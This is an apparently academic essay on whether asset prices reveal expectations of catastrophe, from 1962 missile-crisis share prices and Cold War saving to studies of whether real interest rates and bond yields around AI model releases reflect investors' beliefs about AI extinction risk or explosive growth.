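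A fourth possibility is that many investors expected to die. As Burdekin and Siklos note, a bet on a market collapse would probably have paid off only in a war that killed the investor. Suppose the chance of war was 10% and an investor had an even chance of surviving one. If he cared only about futures in which he was alive, he would act as if the chance of war were 5.3% (0.05 divided by 0.95). Most Americans in a 1963 poll put their odds of survival at even or worse. With even odds, this effect would only halve the response, so it can't explain a market that behaved as if the chance were 1% or less. It could explain such a market if nine in ten investors expected to die.

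Finer's best evidence comes from comparing 601 firms by location. Both government experts and the public thought larger cities were in more danger from a Soviet attack, so he split the firms into those headquartered in the ten largest urban areas and those based elsewhere. On 23 October, shares in the big-city firms fell 0.73 percentage points more than the others, after he adjusted for industry and usual sensitivity to the market. He rarely found a gap that large when he assigned firms to cities at random. The gap narrowed sharply on 9 November, just after the Defense Department published photographs of the missiles being removed. Headquarters location is a crude measure of what a firm would lose in an attack, which should make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

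So investors priced in the risk of nuclear destruction, a disaster with no precedent on American soil, during a week when the overall market's moves were unremarkable for 1962. Comparing assets with different exposure to one threat can reveal a fear that doesn't show up in the market as a whole.

### January and February 2020

China locked down the city of Wuhan on 23 January 2020. Over the next four weeks the S&P 500 rose by about 2%, to a record on 19 February. The VIX was about 14 that day, well below its long-run average of around 20. Barro and Liao's disaster probability follows the VIX closely, so it would presumably have been near zero. Then Italy locked down a group of northern towns, and the S&P 500 fell by 3.4% on 24 February. By 23 March it was 34% below its peak.

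Some markets had moved earlier. The price of copper fell by more than a tenth in the second half of January, and the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell from about 1.9% at the start of the year to under 1.6% by 19 February. Chinese shares dropped by almost 8% on 3 February, when exchanges there reopened after a holiday. Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that American firms with close ties to China did worse than others in the weeks before the crash. Investors had clearly noticed the virus, but they treated it as a Chinese problem, much as investors in July 1914 had treated that month's events as a problem for Austria.

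Ferguson (2020), in *1914 and 2020*, makes the same comparison and notes that both events surprised most people despite many warnings. But prices could have looked calm on 19 February even if investors took the warnings seriously. Ignoring risk aversion, a 10% chance of a 34% fall lowers an index by 3.4%, and good economic news can offset that much. The market regained its peak by August. American output fell by 2–3% in 2020 as a whole, far too little to count as a disaster on Barro's definition, so the case tests whether markets foresaw a crash and a pandemic, not an economic collapse.

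### Fear of nuclear war and saving

People who expect to die in a war soon have little reason to save for retirement, while people who expect to live through a depression have good reason to save more. Whether saving rises or falls therefore indicates which kind of catastrophe people expect. The theory that extinction risk raises interest rates is based on people saving less when they expect to die soon.

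Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, looked for this effect in the United States after 1945. He added a measure of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for the saving rate. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets nearer to midnight the closer it thinks the world is to nuclear war. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater.

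The Doomsday Clock is a poor measure of public fear. Its editors set it at seven minutes to midnight in 1960 and left it there through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, then moved it further from midnight, to twelve minutes, in 1963. The test also has few independent observations, because the editors moved the Clock only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, and inflation, taxes and pensions changed over the same decades.

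In a 1990 study, Slemrod compared saving across rich countries rather than over time. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about four points lower. Fear alone can't plausibly explain so large a difference. Finer reports that almost half of Americans expected a world war within five years when tension was high. At Slemrod's ratio, a 30-point fall in that share as tension eased would have raised the saving rate by about 12 points, but the American private saving rate moved by only a few points during the whole Cold War. Other differences between the countries probably explain much of the difference in saving.

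Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all, and they planned to save less relative to what they already saved. The relation held after controlling for demographic, economic and psychological differences. This is the most convincing of the three designs because it compares people who faced the same tax system and the same news. However, people who tend to live for the moment may both save little and give gloomy survey answers, and controls for personality are unlikely to remove that effect completely. The surveys also took place as the Cold War was ending, when few people probably feared an imminent attack.

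Birth data give some indirect support. Paul Raschky and Liang Choon Wang found more births in states closer to Cuba nine months after the missile crisis. They interpret this as people caring less about the future when they might not survive. The increase in Florida was small, at nearly 0.2 children per thousand women.

All three savings studies find that saving is lower when fear of nuclear war is higher, and the individual data make it reasonable to believe that some people save less because they expect one. None of the studies gives a reliable estimate of how much less, so an economist can't convert a fall in saving into a probability of war.

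### Mistakes and bad luck

The catastrophes of 1914 and 2020 are not enough to show that investors ignore rare dangers, because even correct estimates of risk can look too low when we study only the disasters. Suppose that on 50 separate occasions investors correctly put the chance of disaster at 2%. We should expect one disaster. A historian who studies only that one will see that investors put the risk at 2% just before it happened, and will wrongly conclude that they were blind to the danger.

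A disaster is evidence that a market underestimated the risk if we chose that market before we knew the outcome. Suppose the market implies a 2% chance of disaster, and we think there is a 90% chance that this is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 20%. A disaster is ten times as likely if the true figure is 20%, so seeing one raises our 10% to about 53%. We can't make this update if we chose the case because it ended in disaster.

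To tell whether investors misjudged a risk or were just unlucky, we need to look at every occasion when the same warning sign appeared, including those when no crash followed. If investors judge the risk correctly, they should earn a normal return on average across all these occasions. In 2017, Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong tested this using bank shares in 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012, with rapid growth in bank lending relative to the economy as the warning sign. After such booms, bank shares were more likely to crash and their average return was lower. After the most extreme 5% of booms, their predicted return over the next three years was 37 percentage points below the return on safe debt.

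No level of risk aversion explains why investors would hold a risky asset that they expect to do that badly. If they had understood the danger, they would have demanded a higher return. They accepted a lower one, so they probably neglected the risk. Many of the crashes happened together in the 1930s and in 2008, so the sample contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. But bad luck would have to be very persistent to produce the same pattern across so many countries.

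Tyler Muir's 2017 study compared financial crises, wars and recessions in 14 countries over more than 140 years. Risk premia rose sharply in financial crises but hardly at all in wars, even though consumption fell most in wars and a rare-disaster model would therefore predict the largest rise there. One explanation is that premia depend largely on the financial health of banks and other large investors, who sell quickly when they run short of capital. If this is right, methods based on risk premia will detect threats to banks much better than threats to people. An AI catastrophe that left banks solvent until the last moment might barely affect premia beforehand.

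Baron and Xiong's test needs many repetitions, but there have been few wars between great powers, and a new technology has no past cases. The best substitute is a record of what people believed at the time, such as dated forecasts or surveys of investors, along with the information they had. For instance, case numbers from Wuhan were public in February 2020, which is better evidence that investors neglected the risk than the crash itself.

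### Feared events that never came

From 1954 to 1976 Mexico held the peso at 12.5 to the dollar. Peso deposits still paid more interest than dollar deposits, as if savers expected a devaluation, and for years they seemed to be wrong. Then in August 1976 the peso lost more than a third of its value. Economists use the term "peso problem" for cases where prices look irrational because people reasonably feared an event that did not occur during the period studied.

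Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a disaster that halves the value of shares. Even investors who don't mind risk will want about one extra percentage point of return in quiet years to make up for the expected loss. The chance of 30 years without a disaster is 55%. An economist who studies such a period will see investors earn the extra point every year and lose nothing, and may conclude that they were too pessimistic even though they had the odds right.

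Share prices fall in each near-miss and recover when it passes, so anyone who bought shares in every scare has made money. Finer estimated that a nuclear crisis had a 9% chance of ending in war. At that rate, ten such crises would all end peacefully 39% of the time. At 1% per crisis, they would do so 90% of the time. Ten peaceful endings are therefore only 2.3 times as likely under the lower figure, which is modest evidence that the fear was excessive.

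### Records that survive

More data will eventually solve the peso problem unless the disaster destroys the record. Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Stephen Ross showed in 1995 how the survival of a market distorts its history. Suppose ten stock markets fall from 100 to 50 in a crisis. Five recover to 100, and revolution or occupation wipes out the other five. The price of 50 was right, because it was the average of 100 and zero. But the five surviving markets are the ones with long, clean data, and in those data shares always double after they halve. Researchers who study them will conclude that investors panicked. This is one reason to be careful with American share prices, which researchers use so often partly because the United States had no revolution like the one that wiped out Russian shareholders in 1917.

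In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to human extinction and called the effect the anthropic shadow. Suppose 1,000 planets like ours each have a 10% chance of some catastrophe, and the catastrophe leaves anyone alive to study history in only one case in five. We would expect 900 planets to avoid the catastrophe and 20 to have it but still have historians. Only 20 of the 920 planets with historians, or 2.2%, would then have the catastrophe in their past. Historians who treated that frequency as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 4.6. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, historians would never find one in their past, however common it was.

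Teruji Thomas disputes that this is a bias, and argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the analogy with survivorship fails. The dispute is largely about whether our own survival counts as evidence. Suppose the hazard of extinction over the past 80 years was either 0.1% a year, which gives a 92% chance of surviving the whole period, or 1% a year, which gives 45%. Someone who treats survival like any other observation should roughly double the odds they give the lower hazard. Someone who sets survival aside, because nobody could have observed anything else, learns nothing from those 80 years. The first view seems more natural to me only in that it needs no special rule, but even on that view a factor of two is weak evidence.

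The anthropic shadow usually requires only a small correction for near-misses, because most of the disasters they might have become would have left survivors. If there was a 90% chance that people would still be writing history after a nuclear war in 1962, the factor of 4.6 shrinks to 1.1. The New York Stock Exchange was much less likely than humanity to survive such a war, so the survivorship bias that Brown, Goetzmann and Ross describe distorts Cold War price records more than the anthropic shadow does. Near-misses, whether missile crises or AI incidents, stay in the record, but how much we can learn from them depends on how close each one came to disaster, and share prices in 1962 did not show that.

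## What real interest rates would show if investors expected AI catastrophe

A contract on human extinction has no buyers, but people who expect to die soon may save less. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this idea to AI in an online post. They argued that people who expect AI to make them much richer would also save less, because an extra dollar will matter little to them later. In both cases less money is available to borrow, so real interest rates rise. Because long-term real rates were low, they concluded that either advanced AI was decades away or bonds were badly mispriced.

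They developed the argument in a November 2023 draft paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, and the 2026 version makes the same case. The draft considers two outcomes, one in which aligned AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year and one in which unaligned AI causes human extinction. A disaster that kills millions but leaves the rest of humanity alive fits neither outcome and affects interest rates differently.

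### One formula for doom and boom

In its simplest form, the argument uses the formula

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and δ is the annual hazard of extinction. As in Barro's formula, ρ is impatience, g is growth in consumption per person and γ is risk aversion.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and there is no danger of extinction. The interest rate is then 3%, and a bond that pays one dollar next year costs about 97 cents. If investors now see a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to spend the dollar, the bond is worth 1% less to them, or about 96 cents, and the rate rises to 4%. It would also rise to 4% if they expected growth of 3% instead of 2%, so we cannot tell from the rate alone whether investors fear extinction or expect faster growth.

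In Chow and colleagues' example, growth jumps from 2% to 30% and the real interest rate rises from 3% to 31%. No rate in their data is above 5%. But the example assumes investors are certain about the jump, and uncertainty makes the effect far smaller.

Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out within 30 years. A bond that pays one dollar in 30 years is then worth 10% less to them. Because this loss is spread over 30 years, it raises the annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points.

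| Chance of extinction before the bond pays | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A chance of explosive growth has a similar effect on the 30-year yield. If growth jumped to 30% after 20 years, people would be about 20 times richer after 30 years. With γ at 1, a dollar would then matter to them one twentieth as much as it does today, so the bond would be almost worthless in that future. The effect on the 10-year yield is weaker because growth takes time to make people rich.

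In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%. If investors agreed, and thought it would happen within 30 years if at all, the 30-year real yield would be 0.35 percentage points higher. By comparison, that yield rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% in December. Chow and colleagues say that markets "decisively" reject the idea of transformative AI within ten years. It is fair to conclude that investors are not confident such AI is coming, since a 50% chance of extinction within that time would add almost seven points to the 10-year yield. But investors could give extinction a chance of a few percent without visibly affecting interest rates.

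A chance of stagnation could completely hide the effect of a possible transformation on bond yields, because bonds are most valuable in futures where people are poor. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of a transformation that would make a 30-year bond nearly worthless, and some chance that consumption will not grow at all over those 30 years. In an ordinary future, 2% annual growth makes people 1.8 times as rich, so with γ at 1, a dollar is worth 1.8 times as much to them in the stagnant future. A 12% chance of stagnation would then cancel the effect on the yield. With γ at 4, a dollar is worth about 11 times as much in the stagnant future, and a 1% chance of stagnation would be enough. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the general point that news which raises expected growth can still lower the interest rate if it makes growth uncertain enough.

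### Disasters that people survive

Fear of a disaster that people survive lowers the interest rate, because people save more to prepare for it. In Barro's formula with γ = 1, a 1% annual chance of losing 40% of consumption lowers the rate by 0.01 × (1/0.6 − 1), or about 0.67 percentage points, from 3% in the example to 2.33%. The table shows how different expectations change the rate.

| What investors expect | Change in rate if γ is 1 | Change in rate if γ is 4 |
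|---|---|---|
| 1% annual chance of extinction | +1.0 points | +1.0 points |
| One extra point of growth a year | +1.0 points | +4.0 points |
| 1% annual chance of losing 20% of consumption | −0.25 points | −1.4 points |
| 1% annual chance of losing 40% of consumption | −0.67 points | −6.7 points |

The rate falls further as the expected loss grows. With γ at 1, a 1% annual chance of losing 80% of consumption lowers it by about four percentage points. A 1% annual chance of a disaster that kills everyone, however, raises the rate by one point.

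Many possible AI catastrophes would kill some people and impoverish others. Suppose a disaster would cut the survivors' consumption by 40%, and people care only about futures in which they are alive. With γ at 1, the effects of death and impoverishment on the interest rate cancel if the disaster kills 40% of people. With γ at 4, fear of the disaster lowers the rate unless the disaster would kill more than about 87% of people.

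Investors may fear both extinction and a catastrophe that people would survive. With γ at 4, a 0.15% annual chance of losing 40% of consumption lowers real interest rates enough to offset the increase from a 1% annual chance of extinction. Low rates are therefore poor evidence that investors see no danger from AI.

### Do rates rise with expected growth?

Ordinary bonds make this hard to test, because a researcher has to guess how much inflation investors expected. Chow and colleagues mainly use inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields are real interest rates. The US Treasury has sold its version, called TIPS, since 1997. Yields on inflation-linked bonds are still an imperfect measure of what investors expect, because investors also want compensation for uncertainty about future rates and for holding bonds that are hard to sell.

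The draft compares yields from 14 countries with ten-year growth forecasts that Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters. For a larger sample, Chow and colleagues subtract the same forecasters' inflation expectations from yields on ordinary bonds. They have forecasts for 89 countries, and they adjust yields for the risk of government default.

Yields on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 percentage points higher where expected growth was one point higher. In the larger sample, the difference was only 0.19 points. Chow and colleagues trust changes over time more, because their measures of the level of real rates are imprecise. They compare changes between successive surveys, over two years and over five. All twelve estimates are positive, and on average an extra point of expected growth goes with a 0.53-point rise in the real rate.

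The direction is consistent, but expected growth explains between 1% and 10% of the variation in these changes. Chow and colleagues also left out cases where the growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though most results hold when they are included. Explosive growth would be a change of about 28 points, and small forecast revisions can't show whether the relation would hold on that scale.

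They also find that real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada were higher before decades of faster growth. The data cover 20 to 40 years, so each country contributes only a few separate decades, and the four economies tend to grow together. A planned test of whether growth expectations cause rates to rise, using patent announcements, was unfinished in the November 2023 draft.

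### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Nobody has measured how interest rates respond to the danger of extinction, so Chow and colleagues use evidence from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there, who could now expect to live longer, saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment, also in Malawi, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live.

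Studies also find that people get more schooling when they expect to live longer. Huntington's disease reduces life expectancy to around 60, and people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and years of schooling rose by 3% for each extra year of life expectancy.

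These studies make it plausible that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see. But they concern large changes in personal risk, often confirmed by a doctor or visible in the community. An investor who reads about a 5% risk from AI may not react in the same way. A person with a fatal disease can also save for his children, whereas extinction would leave no heirs, so the response to a believed risk of extinction could be stronger. (The draft says that fear of nuclear war went with higher saving, but Slemrod's studies found lower saving, as the January 2023 post correctly reports.)

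If some people save less, the effect on interest rates depends on how much money they control. Some people might also plan only for futures in which humanity survives, because their savings make no difference in the others. In the model this is a mistake, since money they spend today gives them pleasure whether or not the world ends later. The formula describes what people actually do only if they avoid this mistake.

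### Yields since 2022

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year American real rate at 2.75%. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he considered it within the normal historical range and far below what it would be if investors shared the views of people in San Francisco. He thinks full automation of human labour could eventually make growth accelerate rapidly, but that investors don't expect this in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty.

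He says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% rather than 2% or 3%, so he uses rates only to check extreme scenarios such as 30% growth.

The 30-year rate was 1.15 points higher in March 2026 than at the end of 2022. If fear of extinction explained the whole rise, investors' estimate of the chance of extinction within 30 years would have gone from zero to 29%. If higher expected growth explained it, the average estimate that rates rise 0.53 points for each extra point of expected growth would imply that investors expected growth to be about two points a year higher. But the rise could have nothing to do with AI, and Halperin thinks the larger increase since the pandemic is probably due to central banks raising rates to fight inflation.

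Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, try to explain a related increase in the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The paper uses four models to estimate the rate daily from bond prices, then adds up the changes in the three days around each piece of important news.

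Christensen and Rudebusch find that 52 items of news about government spending and taxes account for only about a fifth of the rise. Meetings of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, account for none of it. The estimates fell around releases of new AI models, as the next section discusses. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that the rest may come from global forces such as foreign investors buying fewer Western assets or the cost of moving to low-carbon energy. If news spreads gradually, their short windows would also miss part of its effect. Most of this one-point rise therefore remains unexplained, and the formula predicts a rise of the same size for an extinction hazard of 1% a year.

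Officials who set interest rates also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the long-run rate. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who raised his estimate of the long-run rate slightly because of higher productivity. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to reduce costs and inflation, which Christensen and Rudebusch take to imply a lower long-run real rate.

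Companies that build AI may also push rates up by borrowing. In the interview, Halperin says that heavy borrowing for data centres probably raises interest rates already. He mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion, which he believes was the largest ever by a company with a good credit rating. Such borrowing can raise rates even if lenders expect neither catastrophe nor explosive growth.

### Who can profit from being right

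Chow and colleagues argue that if the bond market underestimates advanced AI, investors can profit by betting that real rates will rise, and philanthropists can borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research. They estimate that such a mistake would leave at least $1 trillion of possible profit in the market for US Treasury bonds alone. In an efficient market, traders would take this profit and in doing so push rates to the right level.

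This argument works better for a boom than for extinction. Suppose a trader believes extinction is likely within 30 years and nobody else does. He borrows a bond that pays one dollar in 30 years and sells it for 44 cents, its price at a yield of 2.75%. The lender wants security, so the trader has to leave at least 44 cents with a broker. If everyone dies in year 20, he never has to return the bond, but he also never gets to spend the 44 cents.

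The short seller makes money only if the bond's price falls while he is alive. If the yield rises from 2.75% to 3.75%, the bond loses about a quarter of its value, and he can buy it back at a profit. Other investors must become frightened early enough for him to spend that profit. If he expects a sudden catastrophe with no convincing warning, the trade is not worth making, however sure he is that the catastrophe will happen. The trade may also ruin him if yields fall first and his broker demands more collateral.

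Borrowing to spend immediately is closer to what the theory requires. A homeowner with a 30-year mortgage can spend the money now and will never repay most of it if the world ends in ten years. But banks limit how much a person can borrow and usually require repayments to start at once. A small number of worried people could not borrow enough to move interest rates much in a market as large as the Treasury bond market.

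A trader who correctly predicts explosive growth, unlike one who correctly predicts extinction, will be alive to spend the profits, although an extra dollar will matter less to him by then. Low interest rates are therefore stronger evidence against investors expecting a boom than against their expecting extinction. The effect of expected extinction on rates depends mostly on how much ordinary savers worry about it, and they have little reason to study the question carefully.

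### Who receives the gains

It is also uncertain whether an AI boom would raise interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Under the formula, faster growth raises rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable to people. Chow and colleagues discuss two cases in which this would not happen. New products, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, could keep money valuable even to very rich people. People might also care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, in which case growth that lifts everyone equally would not make an extra dollar less valuable. In both cases, the danger of extinction would still raise interest rates.

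The gains might also go to a small group while everyone else kept saving as before. Chow and colleagues accept that this would weaken the effect, but they think it is easy to exaggerate how much. Rich people hold most of the assets, so their decisions affect interest rates most. Chow and colleagues also doubt that growth of 30% a year could happen without benefiting most of the economy.

The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models in which the distribution of the gains matters much more. In the first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI takes over human work, and workers' former income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household controls a share of these systems that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In his baseline case, a household with twice the wealth gets twice the share.

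Households therefore compete to become rich before the technology arrives. Owning capital gives them a chance of a larger share of AI income on top of its ordinary return, so they accept a lower ordinary return. Interest rates rise well above what capital earns in production, presumably because people who lend money instead of buying capital want compensation for getting a smaller share of AI income. Using arrival dates based on current forecasts, Maresca finds one-year interest rates of 10–16% before the technology exists, compared with about 3% without this competition.

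Maresca's 2026 model gives almost the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Bond yields fall slightly at all maturities, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. He concludes that long-term yields are an unreliable guide to whether investors expect transformative AI.

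The simple formula can produce a combination like this if the investors whose trading sets the interest rate are uncertain enough about their future consumption. Adding the term for ordinary risk from Barro's model gives r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ², where σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. With ρ at 1%, γ at 4 and g at 11%, the rate is zero when σ is about 24% a year. A rich country's total consumption varies far less than that, but one person's could vary that much if AI might either take their job or multiply the value of their shares.

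The two models differ both in the direction of the effect and in how much real yields reveal about investors' expectations. If the first is right, a real yield of 2.75% is strong evidence that few investors expect transformative AI soon. If the second is right, the same yield is very weak evidence of what they expect, and shares would be a better indicator because their expected return would be above 20% a year.

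## Bond yields around AI model releases

Economists can test theories about AI and interest rates by checking how bond yields move when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines yields around 30 dates on which a leading laboratory released a new model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, whereas Chow and colleagues' formula predicts a rise if each release made advanced AI seem closer.

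### Why changes can reveal more than levels

The level of the real interest rate is hard to interpret. In the formula r = ρ + δ + γg, nobody observes impatience ρ, and most of γg comes from ordinary growth that has nothing to do with AI. But impatience hardly changes in a few weeks, so it drops out when we subtract the yield before a release from the yield after it:

change in r = change in δ + γ × change in g

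If the 10-year real yield falls from 1.8% to 1.7%, δ + γg has fallen by 0.1 percentage points, whether ρ is zero or 2%.

With this simplification, a change in yields measures only how far investors revised their beliefs. Yields fall by the same 0.1 points if investors cut the annual hazard of extinction from 5% to 4.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. They don't move if a release is exactly as good as investors expected. Other news arrives in the same weeks, and averaging over many releases removes its effect only if it is unrelated to the release dates.

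### Thirty dates and one regression

The four laboratories are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers. The 30 release dates run from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and 16 of them fall in 2025.

Outsiders often see a model early. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measure yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and again from 30 days before to 30 after. The longer windows overlap so much that an average trading day falls inside more than two of them. A simple average would count the same movement in yields several times, so the main results come from a regression:

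change in yield on day t = sum of α_j over all nearby releases + noise

Here j is the number of trading days since a release, and is negative before it. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, one trading day after xAI's Grok 4.1 and four after OpenAI's GPT-5.1. With the shorter window, the regression treats that day's change in yield as α₀ + α₁ + α₄ plus noise. The sum of the estimated α's across the window is the estimated total change around a typical release. The regression assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of neighbouring releases add up, which can only be roughly true.

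The yields are Federal Reserve estimates for zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment at maturity. They cover ordinary Treasury bonds of one to 30 years and TIPS of two to 20 years.

### Inference from few events

Suppose a long-term yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Over 30 trading days, random moves add up to about 33 basis points. Averaging over 30 dates with separate windows would reduce this to 6 basis points, so a measured fall of 10 would be less than two standard deviations from zero. Longer windows give noisier results; with 60-day windows, the average would typically vary by 8.5 basis points instead of 6. If windows overlap, there are also fewer than 30 independent observations.

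The usual formulas for statistical error are unreliable in a sample this small. The first alternative is a placebo test, which runs the same regression on 5,000 lists of random trading days, each with as many days in each calendar year as the real list. If 1% of the random lists produce a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 2%, because the test doubles the share to allow for rises as well as falls.

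The placebo test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which may not be true because a laboratory might rush out a model in response to a rival's release. The time-shift test preserves clusters of releases by keeping the real dates and shifting the whole history of yields relative to them, by up to 199 trading days in either direction. But it assumes that changes in yields followed the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it can use only the 22 dates up to 7 July 2025.

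With 12 bond maturities to test, one might look significant by luck. Andrews and Farboodi correct for this by comparing the largest fall among the 12 with the largest fall in each placebo list.

### What happened to yields

In simple averages, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a model release. Most of the decline started in the 10 to 15 trading days before the release. A ten-basis-point fall in yield raises the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%.

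The table gives the corrected p-values, first for all releases and then for two groups that the next part explains.

| | Placebo dates, 15 days | Placebo dates, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 release dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 dates when forecasters came to expect general AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 dates when they came to expect it later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

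These p-values correct for the number of maturities but not for trying two windows. Doubling the smaller p-value in each pair corrects for the two windows. For all 30 dates, this gives 0.078 with placebo dates and 0.16 with time shifts, which is suggestive evidence at best.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank could have affected yields around one of the dates, 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. The bank had failed four days earlier. Leaving out any single date changes the results little. Leaving out any three never reverses their direction, but sometimes makes them statistically insignificant. When the 17 dates are split into three periods (late 2022 to 2023, 2024 and 2025), yields fell around the releases in each period. At long maturities, the falls remain unusual when compared with yield changes around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation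 reports or Treasury auctions.

The September 2025 version of the paper has a less reassuring result. Andrews and Farboodi also measured the size of yield changes regardless of direction, expecting unusually large moves around releases, some up and some down. The moves were no larger than at other times, but more of them were downward. If releases gave bond investors a lot of new information, the moves should have been larger than usual. Surprises should also not keep moving yields in the same direction, because investors who noticed the pattern could buy bonds before the next release.

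Christensen and Rudebusch found a similar fall in the natural rate of interest, but they also used bond prices, so their result is only partly independent evidence.

### Releases that brought general AI closer

A fall in yields could mean that investors found the new models disappointing. To check this, Andrews and Farboodi use the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the public predicts when a single AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests, including conversation, robotics and knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

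The falls in yields are concentrated in the 17 releases. For the other 13, yields didn't change significantly at any maturity under either test. This alone doesn't prove that the two groups differ, because a moderate effect can go undetected in a small group. A better test ranks all 30 releases by the change in the forecast and by the change in yield. For 20-year Treasury bonds and the shorter window, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.59 (corrected p-value 0.003), so yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved closer by more. With the longer window, the correlation is only 0.17 (corrected p-value 0.441).

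If the shorter window is the right one, disappointment with AI doesn't explain the change in yields well. The simple formula doesn't either, unless investors expect more capable AI to reduce growth or make extinction less likely.

It is also odd that yields did not rise around the 13 slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these were mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17. However, it did not change around nine of the 13 and was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so this explanation relies on a few early releases.

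### Two bonds that pay on the same day

After extinction, a Treasury bond and a TIPS are equally worthless. They would also be almost worthless if AI made everything so plentiful that nobody needed money, an outcome known as post-scarcity. Let π be the chance that one of these happens before the bonds pay. Each price is then 1 − π multiplied by what the bond would be worth if money still mattered, and in the ratio of the two prices the 1 − π cancels:

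Treasury price / TIPS price = Treasury value if money still matters / TIPS value if money still matters

Suppose a 20-year Treasury bond costs 40 cents and a 20-year TIPS costs 65 cents, a ratio of 0.615. If investors lower π from 10% to 5%, both prices rise by 5.6%, to 42.2 and 68.6 cents, and the ratio stays at 0.615. If they instead expect inflation to be 0.1 points a year lower, the Treasury bond's price rises by about 2% while the TIPS price stays the same, so the ratio rises to 0.628.

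Around the 30 releases, the ratio hardly changed at short maturities but rose at long ones. The rise is marginally significant from nine years upwards, and more so at longer maturities. This rules out the explanation that yields fell *only* because investors thought extinction or post-scarcity less likely.

The test does not rule out a large role for extinction. Lower expected inflation could explain the whole change in the ratio but not the fall in TIPS yields, which a reduced fear of extinction could explain entirely. The test also can't distinguish extinction from post-scarcity. And TIPS are harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds, so the ratio can rise simply because investors want assets they can sell quickly.

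The gap between Treasury and TIPS yields, a common measure of expected inflation, fell at all maturities around the 13 slower releases. Around the 17 faster releases, its decline was marginally significant only at the longest maturities. This weakens the test further, because the evidence against a pure extinction explanation is weakest for the faster releases, around which yields fell most.

### From basis points to beliefs

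To convert the falls into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates. A forward rate is the interest rate that today's bond prices imply for a loan between two future dates, here from year 10 to a year h between 11 and 20. In their model, it is approximately

forward rate = constant + δ + γg − ½γ²(h − 10)s²

Here g is the long-run growth that investors expect from AI, and s measures their uncertainty about it. A change in δ or g moves all forward rates by the same amount, but a change in s moves distant ones more, because an error in a growth rate compounds every year.

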